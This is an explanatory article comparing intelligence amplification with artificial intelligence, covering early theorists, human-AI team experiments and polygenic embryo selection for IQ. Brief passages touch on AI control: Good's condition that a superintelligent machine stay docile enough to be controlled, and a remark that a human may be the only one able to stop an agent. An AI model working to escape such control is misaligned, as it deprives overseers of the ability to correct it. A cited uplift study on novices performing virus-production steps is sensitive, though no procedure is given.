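# Intelligence amplification and artificial intelligence as routes to a post-human future, and how much of it people today can conceive

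## The terms and where the question came from

Intelligence amplification (IA) and artificial intelligence (AI) are two proposed ways to create minds far more capable than any human's. IA extends what human minds can do through better tools, closer connections to computers, drugs, genetic changes or implants. In AI, engineers build machines that do cognitive work, and the superhuman ability would belong to a system that doesn't need a human mind as one of its parts. Writers have discussed both since the 1950s, at first mostly as engineering proposals for solving hard problems, and later as ways humans might stop being the most capable minds on Earth.

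### What the words mean

Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems of every kind that people use their minds for, such as proving a theorem, designing a bridge, guessing what a rival will do, or noticing that a question makes no sense. Psychologists measure part of this ability with IQ tests. Test makers set the average score at 100 and scale the rest so that one standard deviation, the usual unit of spread around an average, is 15 points. If scores follow a bell curve, about two people in three score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 2,300 scores above 150. An IQ score is therefore a rank within a population, and it has no clear meaning for a mind that has no peers.

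In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024), the researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT, calls IQ a very imperfect but workable proxy for problem-solving ability. He aims to create many people seven standard deviations above the average, which is an IQ of 205. On the bell curve, about one person in a trillion would reach that level, so almost certainly none of the eight billion people now alive does.

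Superhuman intelligence means ability well beyond the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic and a chess program is better than anyone at chess, but neither is superhumanly intelligent in this sense because each excels in only one narrow area. In *The Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (2010) set a slightly higher bar, describing creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

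A posthuman is a being whose capacities greatly exceed what any present human can reach. It could be a descendant of ours, an altered person or a machine. A single posthuman living quietly would have little effect on the world. The post-human transition is the change after which beings of greater than human intelligence, rather than present-day humans, do most to shape what happens. The definition leaves open whether humans would survive this change, perhaps in comfort.

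### Amplifiers, partners and the ultraintelligent machine

W. Ross Ashby, a British pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), named the idea of an intelligence amplifier. Ashby (1956) began *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* by complaining that civilisation had grown beyond anyone's understanding. He thought looking for a new Archimedes would not help much, because tests found few people with IQs over 150 and none over 200. He compared this to the Romans' shortage of muscle power, where the right solution was the steam engine rather than breeding stronger slaves. Ashby reckoned that a modern workman has a thousand horsepower at his disposal and muscles that supply about a tenth of one, a ratio of ten thousand to one. The same ratio applied to an average mind gives an IQ of a million. No test could confirm such a score, so the number is rhetorical,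 but Ashby was serious about amplifying intelligence.

Ashby took seriously the obvious objection that a machine cannot be cleverer than its designer because it can only do what it was built to do. He answered that solving a problem is a matter of selection, since producing candidate answers is easy. He calculated that the molecules in a cubic centimetre of air, if their left and right turns are read as a code, spell out a correct trigonometric equation over a hundred thousand times a second. They also spell out every wrong version, and a mathematician is someone who can reject those. Selection can also happen in two stages. A man who chooses between two plumbers makes a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds that plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of 15.6 bits. The small selection sets off a much larger one, rather as a stoker's shovelling releases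 far more energy than his arms supply.

Ashby's machine would work on the same principle. The designer specifies what counts as a solution and connects the machine to a source of random variation. The machine then rejects states until one meets the condition, and stops. The serious difficulty is time. A problem with a thousand components, each of which can take a hundred values, has 100 to the power of 1,000 combinations, and no conceivable machine could try them all. If the machine can settle each component separately, however, it needs only 100,000 trials, which take a little over a day at one trial a second. Ashby argued that social and economic problems probably do break up in this way to some extent, though he admitted that nobody had explored the question properly. Because the human plays no part once the search begins, his "intelligence amplifier" would today be considered a proposal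 for AI.

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist, wanted people to remain part of intellectual work as computers took on more of it. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) reported an informal study of his own working day, made in 1957. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time preparing to think, by finding information, plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into a common form. He was the only subject and acknowledged that the sampling was poor. Still, the result suggested that a fast machine could take over most of the hours of intellectual work and leave the most important part to people. People would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, run them and display the results quickly enough for the two to work together on a problem that had not been fully formulated in advance.

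Licklider took the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it describes relationships like that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, each of which depends on the other. He saw the partnership of people and computers as something between ordinary tools, which only extend a person's arm or eye, and artificial intelligence. He did not expect it to last, so on his view IA is an interim stage before AI. He conceded that machines alone would probably come to dominate thinking in the distant future, and saw no point in arguing with AI enthusiasts about it. An Air Force study group had guessed that machines would do little militarily significant thinking by themselves before 1980. That would leave five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

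In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart (1962), the engineer later famous for the computer mouse, defined the title phrase as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He wanted to improve the whole system of a person and the language, artifacts and methods that person is trained to use. A change in one small part of this system can spread through the rest. For example, Engelbart imagined a typewriter that could copy any passage the user swept with a stylus. He pointed out that easy copying would change how people draft, then how they organise their notes, then how complicated a line of thought they could follow.

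Engelbart also tried the idea in reverse, by tying a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, larger and more tiring. He then asked what commerce, government and careful argument would have looked like if nobody had ever had a better writing tool. The experiment shows only that a clumsy pencil makes writing harder, and the rest is conjecture, but the exercise is a good way to see how much of what passes for individual intelligence depends on equipment.

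Engelbart at first rejected Ashby's term "intelligence amplification", then adopted it on the condition that it not imply any attempt to raise native human intelligence. In his usage, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system that the person is part of. Within six years, the same phrase had been used for both a machine that searches by itself and a human being with better equipment.

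The British mathematician I. J. Good considered only machines. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His best-known argument is that, since designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than any human and could design machines better than itself. Those machines could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

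The argument is valid as far as the second machine. Good called the explosion unquestionable, but it depends on how large each improvement is and how much harder the next one becomes, and he established neither. If each generation makes only a small gain, with more effort than the last, the series might level off. The argument also does not explain how humans would build the first ultraintelligent machine, which Good thought would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He considered it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but no one did.

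Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But his remark about the last invention came with a condition, that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Researchers now call the problem behind that condition alignment, meaning how to make an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or humanity intend.

### Vinge's four routes

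Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, an essay he first presented at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, brought the machine and the amplified human under one heading. Technology was about to create entities with greater than human intelligence, he argued, and it might do so in any of four ways:

- Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, "wake up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
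- Interfaces between computers and people become so intimate that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biological science finds means to improve natural human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since if one failed, the others would remain. He called the event the Singularity, a point at which old models of the world stop working, and the time after it the Posthuman era. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled John von Neumann using the word "singularity" in the 1950s for the acceleration of technology in general. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity and the acceleration secondary. He broadened Good's idea of runaway intelligence, so that greater intelligence from any source would drive faster progress, including progress towards still greater intelligence.

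A friend had reminded Vinge that AI enthusiasts had been promising success within thirty years for thirty years, so he gave fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast on the steady improvement of computer hardware, so it covers the first three routes, which depend on hardware, but gives no date for biology. He also acknowledged that the forecast might fail if single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. In that case, the hardware of 1992 could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain, and progress might level off with powerful machines that never woke up. In 2010 he reviewed the forecast and kept the same dates.

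### How the meaning of IA shifted

Vinge used "intelligence amplification" for the second and third of his routes, networks and interfaces, and treated biology as a separate route. He thought amplification was probably an easier route than pure AI. Most of his examples were projects a computer science department could work on, including teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, software for group work, and the Internet. He set a low threshold, counting any improvement in people's access to information as in some sense already a gain over natural intelligence. He thought a person with a Ph.D. and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test then in existence. This is Engelbart's amplified system again, and such a test would reveal little about the person within it. Vinge did not separate amplification from biology entirely, since he also suggested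 connecting the developing brains of animal embryos to simulated neural structures. In a later talk he dropped the separation and listed both interface research and bioscience as ways in which IA might come about (Vinge, 2005).

More recent writers on "human intelligence amplification" mostly use the term for biological methods. TsviBT's survey is mainly about changing brains by editing genes in adults, choosing or editing the genome from which a child develops, transplanting neurons, or wiring brain tissue to other brain tissue. It also includes brain emulation, the attempt to run a copy of a particular brain as software. A short section near the end covers tools for thinking, and in it he dismisses software aids, large language models and ordinary brain-computer interfaces as far too weak for what he wants. This rules out most of what Vinge called IA in 1993. He argues that nobody understands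 human thinking well enough to write code that would substantially improve it. His later essay, *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), uses HIA to mean increasing the brainpower of humanity in general.

Engineers, meanwhile, have stayed closer to Engelbart's idea. *Intelligence Augmentation*, from IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, applies the related term "intelligence augmentation" to decision-support software, wearable devices and AI "copilots". It treats the human as the primary agent and the technology as an added layer.

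The difference matters because people tend to apply claims about one kind of IA to another. Vinge's opinion that IA is easier than AI was about workstations and networks, so it doesn't support the idea that gene editing is easier than AI. From here on, IA broadly means any increase in what human minds can do, whether through tools, interfaces, drugs, genes or implants. Where an argument holds for only some of these, it is better to name them.

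Even with the terms fixed, it is not obvious how deeply the two routes differ. A scientist who relies on an AI system for most of her reasoning, or software copied from a brain, could plausibly belong to either route, and how such cases are classified affects which route might arrive first and which would be safer. It is also unclear how far each route can go, and in particular whether a mind that includes a human brain has a limit that a machine does not. Nor is it clear how much of this anyone can conceive now. Vinge wrote that science-fiction writers, who imagine such things in detail for a living, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future", and it is quite possible to use a phrase like "superhuman intelligence" correctly while having almost no idea what such a mind would do.

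## Where amplification ends and artificial intelligence begins

People who contrast IA with AI usually have one of four criteria in mind, often without saying which.

- By location, an ability counts as IA if the extra computation happens in a human brain, and as AI if it happens in a machine.
- By direction, it counts as IA if a human's goals and judgement steer the work, wherever the computation happens.
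- By removal, it counts as IA if performance falls when the human drops out, and as AI if the machine does at least as well alone.
- By retention, it counts as IA only if the person still has the ability once the tool is gone.

Removal is closest to the definition of AI as a route that needs no human mind, but that definition might be a poor one, so the match doesn't settle the matter.

### Six hard cases

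The Ph.D. in the first row is Vinge's example of a person taking a written intelligence test with the help of a 1993 workstation. The chess engine is a current one.

| Case | Location | Direction | Removal | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ph.D. with a workstation | Mixed: she reasons, the machine looks things up and calculates | IA | IA: the workstation can't take the test | AI: her score drops back |
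| Chess player with an engine | AI | IA: the player chooses every move | AI: the engine plays as well alone | AI |
| Manager approving an AI agent's work | AI | IA if she judges the work, AI if she signs everything | Depends on the errors she catches | AI |
| Implant with an AI co-processor | Unclear: inside the skull, but on a chip | IA if the wearer's aims steer it | Depends on what the chip can do without the brain | AI: the ability goes when the chip is off |
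| Genetically enhanced child | IA | IA | IA | IA: there is no tool to take away |
| Edited brain emulation | AI: it runs on a computer | IA if the person's goals survive the editing | Unclear: there is no separate human to remove | Unclear: the edits are part of the mind |

Only the genetically enhanced child gets the same result all four times. Her parents and their doctors chose her genome, but she thinks with her own brain, which nobody can unplug, and for her own purposes.

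Retention fits the everyday sense of "smarter", in which learning long division makes a pupil smarter and borrowing a calculator does not. But it would class nearly every tool as AI, even a workstation with no intelligence of its own, and most of what Licklider and Engelbart proposed would no longer count as amplification. Retention tracks learning, and AI can apparently raise performance without much of it. In *Generative AI and the temporary upskilling of knowledge workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave some consultants at the firm BCG ChatGPT and trained others in using Google search and technical forums, then set both groups data-science problems outside their field. The ChatGPT group did better on all three kinds of problem, according to HeadTopics, a Japanese news site, but the researchers, who compared the effect to wearing an exoskeleton, found no sign that the group kept the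 knowledge afterwards.

Using AI could leave a person less capable on her own than she was before, even if it improves what she and the AI can do together. *cyborg evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a software engineer working without AI today would be much slower than an engineer was before language models existed. The post illustrates this with numbers that look invented and doesn't measure it.

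Direction works well as a test for a manager who sets a task, reads what the agent produces and sends back what is wrong. It gives a strange result for the chess player, who chooses every move but wins only by following the engine's recommendations. Direction is also hard to observe, because a manager's signature doesn't show whether the manager studied the proposal before signing it.

TsviBT counts brain emulation as human amplification, which makes sense as long as the edited software still thinks roughly as the person did. Whether the removal criterion applies depends on whether the emulation counts as a human mind, which no performance test can settle.

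### The extended mind

Using location to distinguish IA from AI has a weakness. If being inside the head is enough, a surgeon could turn AI into IA by moving a chip from a desk into someone's skull, without changing what it computes.

The philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that the skull is the wrong place to draw the line. Their first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. One player rotates a shape in her imagination to see whether it will fit. A second presses a button that rotates it on the screen. A third, in the future, has an implant that performs the rotation as quickly as the computer does. Rotating a shape by 90 degrees in the imagination takes about a second and doing it with the button about a third of that, so real players press the button partly to find out where the piece could go. The argument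 then runs as follows:

1. The rotation in the third player's implant is part of her thinking, just as the first player's mental rotation is.
2. The rotation on the second player's screen does the same job in solving the problem, and the relevant difference is only that it happens outside her head.
3. If something outside the head does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened inside, then it is part of the person's thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.
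4. So the rotation on the screen is part of the second player's thinking.

Clark and Chalmers then extended the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled the address, because the information was available to guide her. Otto's notebook plays the same role for him, so if that role is what makes something a belief, he also had the belief before he opened the notebook.

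Clark and Chalmers count Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has it when it matters, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds without checking. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it, though they were less sure that this condition is necessary. They didn't intend their argument to cover every reference book in the library.

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa made what became the main objection, that the argument confuses causing with constituting. A mathematician's pencil may affect her reasoning at every step, but that doesn't make the pencil part of her mind. Clark replied that the notebook counts as part of the mind because of the role its contents play. Constant interaction was never supposed to be enough, and it matters only because it lets the contents play that role. The notebook can be part of a mind without thinking by itself, just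 as a single neuron can.

The reply answers the charge of confusion, but it leaves a factual dispute about how similar the roles are. Human memory fades, blends related events and brings things up unasked, and a paper notebook does none of this. The parity principle also works in reverse, because it requires only that we treat the two cases alike. Someone who is certain that the rotation on the screen isn't thinking can conclude that the rotation in the implant isn't thinking either.

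Location can't separate IA from AI, because moving a chip a few centimetres in either direction doesn't change what it contributes. If the argument works, a person with a tool can literally be "smarter", and the word needn't apply only to Engelbart's larger system. But the person has to have the tool as reliably as Otto has his notebook, so a workstation that she visits once a week wouldn't qualify.

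AI systems also fit the conditions badly because Otto had already accepted everything in his notebook, whereas a language model's answer may be something its user has never thought of. A user who believes every answer meets the condition of automatic trust better than one who checks, so the conditions imply that the more credulous user has the larger mind. The argument also doesn't measure how much each part contributes. A person closely connected to a machine that does all the reasoning might form a very capable extended mind with it, but the machine could be just as capable without her.

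### Chess players and their engines

Chess offers a long record of what happens to human-computer teams as the computers improve. In 1993, when programs could already beat almost all humans, Vinge suggested allowing such teams into some tournaments to find out whether a person could use that power "to get something even better".

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which players could consult any people or computers. Grandmasters entered with chess engines, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three ordinary computers. They were skilled at querying their engines and comparing the output. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

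By the removal criterion, such a team was a case of IA. But the evidence comes from only one tournament and doesn't isolate what the humans added. Some of the advantage may have come from running several engines and noticing where they disagreed, which a program could also do.

Engines then improved enormously. From 2017, programs that had learned by playing against themselves overtook those built on hand-written rules for judging positions, and the strongest engines now play far better than any world champion. A person who overrules an engine is much more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. Players can still prepare openings or decide which positions to give more computing time, but this rarely affects the result in top-level correspondence chess, where the rules permit engines and the great majority of games end in draws. This may be partly due to chess itself, since near-perfect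 play by both sides leaves little for anyone to add.

A freestyle chess player today does much the same as the winners did in 2005. He reads the engine's suggestions, compares them and decides. But by the removal test, the partnership has moved most of the way from IA to AI because the engine has changed.

### Experiments on people working with AI

For work outside chess, it helps to have three scores: H for the human alone, A for the machine alone and T for the two together. Most claims that AI makes people better at something are about T minus H, whereas the removal criterion uses T minus A, which is what the human adds.

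Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each of the 370 comparisons as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of scores within the groups. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by a g of 0.64, but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone, by 0.23.

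The averages combine gains and losses. The combination outperformed the human by 0.46 when the human was better alone, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better alone. A human made the final decision in more than 95 per cent of the systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task than the AI are also worse at knowing when to overrule it.

One experiment gave people the same interface and equally accurate AI advice on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the two together 90. Compared with the AI alone, adding a person raised accuracy by 17 percentage points on birds but lowered it by 4 on reviews. Yet the AI's help improved people's own accuracy more on reviews, by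 14 points against 9 on birds. A person can therefore gain most from an AI system on a task the system would do better alone.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, and many asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI, which produces text, code or images, and found much the same pattern in 420 papers. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 and fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. AI agents did the searching and extracted the numbers, and the human checks on their work were small. The result also covers only peer-reviewed experiments, which tend to lag behind the newest models. A more serious problem for the removal criterion is that only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone. Researchers usually test whether AI helps people, and seldom test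 whether adding a person improves on the AI's own performance.

The best-known trial of AI in programming has the same gap. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers randomly chose whether to allow AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with it. So in early 2025 AI tools did not amplify these experts, at least in speed.

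METR, the research organisation behind that trial, began a second one in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. New recruits took an estimated 4 per cent less time, and that interval also includes no effect. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because developers avoided the half of the experiment that required them to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent said they had held back some tasks for this reason. Lower pay than in the first trial may also have put people off.

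METR has since surveyed 349 technical workers. In the results, published in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable, but the first trial is a good reason to distrust such reports. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that doesn't need a group without AI. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models and had eight hours to make a program for training a model run faster. Those using the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved with Opus 4.6 in eight. This shows how much a better model adds to a partnership, but not what the person adds.

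Physical work is different, because a language model cannot do it itself. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with little laboratory experience work in a biology laboratory for eight weeks. Half could use the Internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Their main tasks covered the essential steps for producing a virus. In the group with language models, 5.2 per cent completed all of these tasks, against 6.6 per cent in the group without, a difference well within chance. Other results hinted at a benefit. The language-model group got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that it was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, though the range of plausible values included no benefit. Both groups rated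 YouTube the most helpful resource.

This is clearly IA by the removal criterion, since nothing would have happened in the laboratory without the novices. But it is very weak IA, and the criterion can only show which route an ability belongs to, not how strong it is.

### How a partnership changes route

Despite this limit, removal separates the routes better than the other criteria do. Location depends on where someone puts the chip, direction can't distinguish a person who exercises judgement from one who only signs off, and retention excludes nearly all tools. Removal concerns whether the machine can work without a person, which is what makes AI a separate route, and researchers can test this by running the machine alone.

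An AI agent built to wait for approval will stop if the manager goes home, but this proves only that it needs her approval. A fairer test would replace her with a program that always approves, and compare the results. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, give some idea of what such reviewers do. They followed about 700 firms from 2021 to March 2026 and found that adopting coding agents raised the amount of code written by 30 per cent. Completed work hardly rose, and their estimate rules out an increase of more than 12 per cent. Reviews took longer, and more submissions needed revision. The reviewers were evidently not approving everything, but the data can't show whether the errors they caught were worth the delay.

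The verdict also applies only to a particular task at a particular time. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. On smaller, self-contained jobs, the machine alone is often enough. El País (Uruguay) reported that in a test built from 240 real freelance projects, Claude Fable 5.2 met the required standard on 41.25 per cent, against 21.25 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. The newspaper also reported that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, a researcher at Anthropic, had worked with Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and that several independent programs had accepted the proof. Whether this was an amplified mathematician or an AI with a human colleague depends on what Claude would have done without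 him, which can't be determined from the proof, even if it is correct.

Removing the person to see whether performance drops also does not show who is in charge. A person who adds nothing to performance may still be the only one able to stop the machine, so who directs it still matters for questions of control.

The gradual shift from amplification to artificial intelligence is easiest to see in ordinary software. BBC Science Focus' *Augmented Intelligence* describes a word processor that checks spelling, then rewords a sentence, then writes the whole piece. At each stage the writer asks for help, accepts the result, and probably does better work than before. In the terms used above, T minus H keeps growing while T minus A shrinks. The writer sees T every day and may remember H, but she rarely sees A, because she would have to let the machine do the job without her.

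There is also no single moment when T minus A reaches zero. Machines become good enough at different tasks at different times, and even within one kind of work the change is gradual. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents completed 23 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone in March and 46 per cent in October. A manager could decide that the work had passed to the agents when she caught fewer than one error in a hundred submissions, but one in fifty or one in two hundred would be just as defensible. To find out whether the agents still needed her, her firm would have to run them without her for a while, and it has little reason to try this as long as the results keep improving.

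## Raising intelligence through genes

Genetic enhancement is the clearest example of intelligence amplification, and companies already sell a weak form of it, embryo selection, to couples having fertility treatment. Stronger forms would change DNA directly or breed several generations of embryos in a laboratory, but nobody has yet used them to make anyone more intelligent.

### How embryo selection works

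In vitro fertilisation (IVF) begins with hormones that bring several of a woman's eggs to maturity at once. A clinic collects the eggs and fertilises them outside the body. A typical cycle gives three to eight viable embryos, with a median of five (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019, *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*). The clinic takes a few cells from each embryo, and a laboratory reads their DNA and calculates a polygenic score for each embryo. No one alters any DNA; the parents decide which embryo to transfer to the womb, normally starting with the highest score.

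To build the scores, researchers compare the genomes of hundreds of thousands of people with their results on cognitive tests and estimate how much better the carriers of each variant do on average. Thousands of variants matter, and nearly all have tiny effects. To score an embryo, the laboratory counts its copies of each variant, multiplies each count by the estimated effect and adds up the results.

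The average gain, compared with picking one of the embryos at random, is approximately

expected gain ≈ i(n) × r × 15 / √2

Here n is the number of embryos, and i(n) is how far the highest of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The correlation between the polygenic score and IQ is r, and r² is the share of the variance in IQ that the score explains. Multiplying by 15 converts standard deviations to IQ points. The √2 accounts for one couple's children having only about half the genetic variance of the whole population.

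Selecting the highest-scoring of ten embryos, using a genetic score that explains 12 per cent of the variance in IQ, would gain about 5.7 IQ points on average. The highest of ten draws is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the square root of 0.12 is 0.346, and the standard deviation of IQ is 15 points. Siblings vary less genetically than the general population, so the product is divided by the square root of 2, giving 1.54 × 0.346 × 15 / 1.414. The table gives the same calculation for other scores and numbers of embryos.

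| Share of IQ variance explained | 2 embryos | 5 embryos | 10 embryos | 100 embryos | 1,000 embryos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| 12% | 2.1 | 4.3 | 5.7 | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| 19% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 | 24.3 |

Extra embryos soon add little. A couple with 1,000 embryos would gain only about twice as much as a couple with ten, because each further step into the tail of a bell curve takes many more embryos. A better genetic score helps more, but the gain is proportional to r, the score's correlation with intelligence, so doubling the gain requires a score that explains four times as much variance.

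### What comes off the total

The formula assumes that a score predicts differences between siblings as well as its correlation among strangers would suggest, but scores for cognitive traits often predict them less well. Parents who pass on variants associated with high test results may also provide more books, better schools and a richer neighbourhood, which raises the score's correlation with test results among unrelated people. A couple's embryos would all grow up in the same home, so this part of the correlation doesn't help in choosing between them. This loss is in addition to the √2, which only accounts for siblings having less genetic variation.

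Lin, Procopio and colleagues compared siblings from childhood to early adulthood and found that about half of the scores' predictive power came from differences between families, according to a summary of *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence, Cognitive Abilities*. The 5.7 points in the example fall to about 4 if that means half of the variance explained, or to under 3 if it means that each point of score is worth half as much. Other scores lose much less. But scores for years of education, which researchers often use as a stand-in for cognitive ability, explain about 15 per cent of the variance among unrelated white Americans, about 5 per cent among siblings, and almost none among people of colour, according to Emily Merchant's figures, published by UC Davis. Most people in the underlying studies have European ancestry, so the prediction would be much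 less accurate for other couples.

The highest-scoring embryo may have the wrong number of chromosomes, not survive freezing, fail to implant, or miscarry, and the couple then moves to the next on the list. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, the independent writer Gwern Branwen modelled these losses using records from two groups of IVF patients. Selecting from ten embryos with the best score of 2016 would have gained about 3 points if none were lost, but the model gave 0.39 points for one group and 0.68 for the other. Part of the shortfall is that real patients seldom have ten good embryos. Young women with no fertility problems would do better, but they have the least reason to go through IVF.

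### From the 2014 table to the 14-point claim

Most later writers start from the estimate that Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points. *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), a blog post about the paper, explains that Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples. They estimated that one round of selection would gain 4.2 IQ points from choosing the better of two embryos, 11.5 from the best of ten, 18.8 from the best of 100 and 24.3 from the best of 1,000.

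These numbers are in the bottom row of the table above. They assume a spread of 7.5 points among siblings, which requires a score that explains half of the variance in IQ, and no published score comes near that. Shulman and Bostrom were asking what selection could do once genetics had matured, and they left out embryo losses. For repeated selection they gave only upper limits, of 65 points after five generations of choosing one in ten and 130 after ten, and they expected the real gains to be smaller because returns diminish. They concluded that selection alone would probably have significant but not drastic effects over fifty years, while eggs and sperm made from stem cells could allow very large changes.

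Karavani and colleagues checked the single-round arithmetic against real genomes. They randomly paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men whose cognitive ability had been measured, making 500 imaginary couples, and simulated ten embryos for each couple by shuffling the DNA as reproduction does. The genetic score they used explained 4.3 per cent of the variance in IQ. Selecting the top-scoring embryo gained about 3 IQ points on average, or about 2.5 with five embryos. Gains for individual couples ranged from roughly 1 point to 7.

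These gains are predictions, and the result for any one child is far less certain. Karavani and colleagues worked out an example with a score that explains 15 per cent of the variance in IQ, on the generous assumption that the score and the parents' own IQs together capture the entire genetic contribution. The selected child of average parents would have an expected IQ of about 106, but 95 per cent of such children would fall between 88 and 125, and about one in four would be below the population average. The team also studied 28 real families with nearly ten grown-up children each. They had no IQ data for these families, so they used height, which genetic scores predict much better. In most families, the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

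In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, an American company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, announced a set of models called Vitruvian. Its founder, Kian Sadeghi, wrote that the intelligence model "can optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) reported that the company's white paper defines the figure more carefully, as an expected gap of 14.3 points between the highest and lowest of ten embryos. By choosing the top embryo instead of an average one, a couple would gain about 7 points with ten embryos, or about 5 with five. They would gain 14 points only if they would otherwise have picked the lowest of the ten. MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026) noted that the company's online calculator also displays the gap between top and bottom.

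The company's 7 points follow from the formula. According to the white paper, the score explains about 19 per cent of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings, and the table's row for 19 per cent gives 7.1 points for ten embryos and 5.4 for five. The gain is about double what Karavani and colleagues found, as expected for a score that explains more than four times as much of the variance. The company's claim therefore depends on whether the 19 per cent is right.

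Nucleus tested the score on about 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. They had taken a test of verbal and numerical reasoning with only 13 questions, and people's results on it change noticeably when they retake it. The company therefore raised its figure to estimate how well the score would predict ability if the test had no random error. This correction is standard, and reasonable here because an embryo inherits ability rather than a test result, but it is large. Retests suggest that about 60 per cent of the variation in results reflects lasting differences between people. On that basis, the unadjusted share would be about 11 per cent and the gain from ten embryos would be 5.5 points, close to the worked example.

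Before the announcement, the geneticist Sasha Gusev had argued for a lower ceiling in *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. He cited a large sibling study's estimate that common genetic variants can explain at most 14 per cent of the variance in IQ within families, however many people researchers test. In his simulation of 100,000 families, using a score that captured all 14 per cent to choose among ten embryos gained only 6 points. He compared this gain with the typical 8-point difference between one person's results on tests taken a month apart. His 14 per cent may not be directly comparable with the company's 19. If it refers to ordinary test results, the same correction for random error would raise it above 20.

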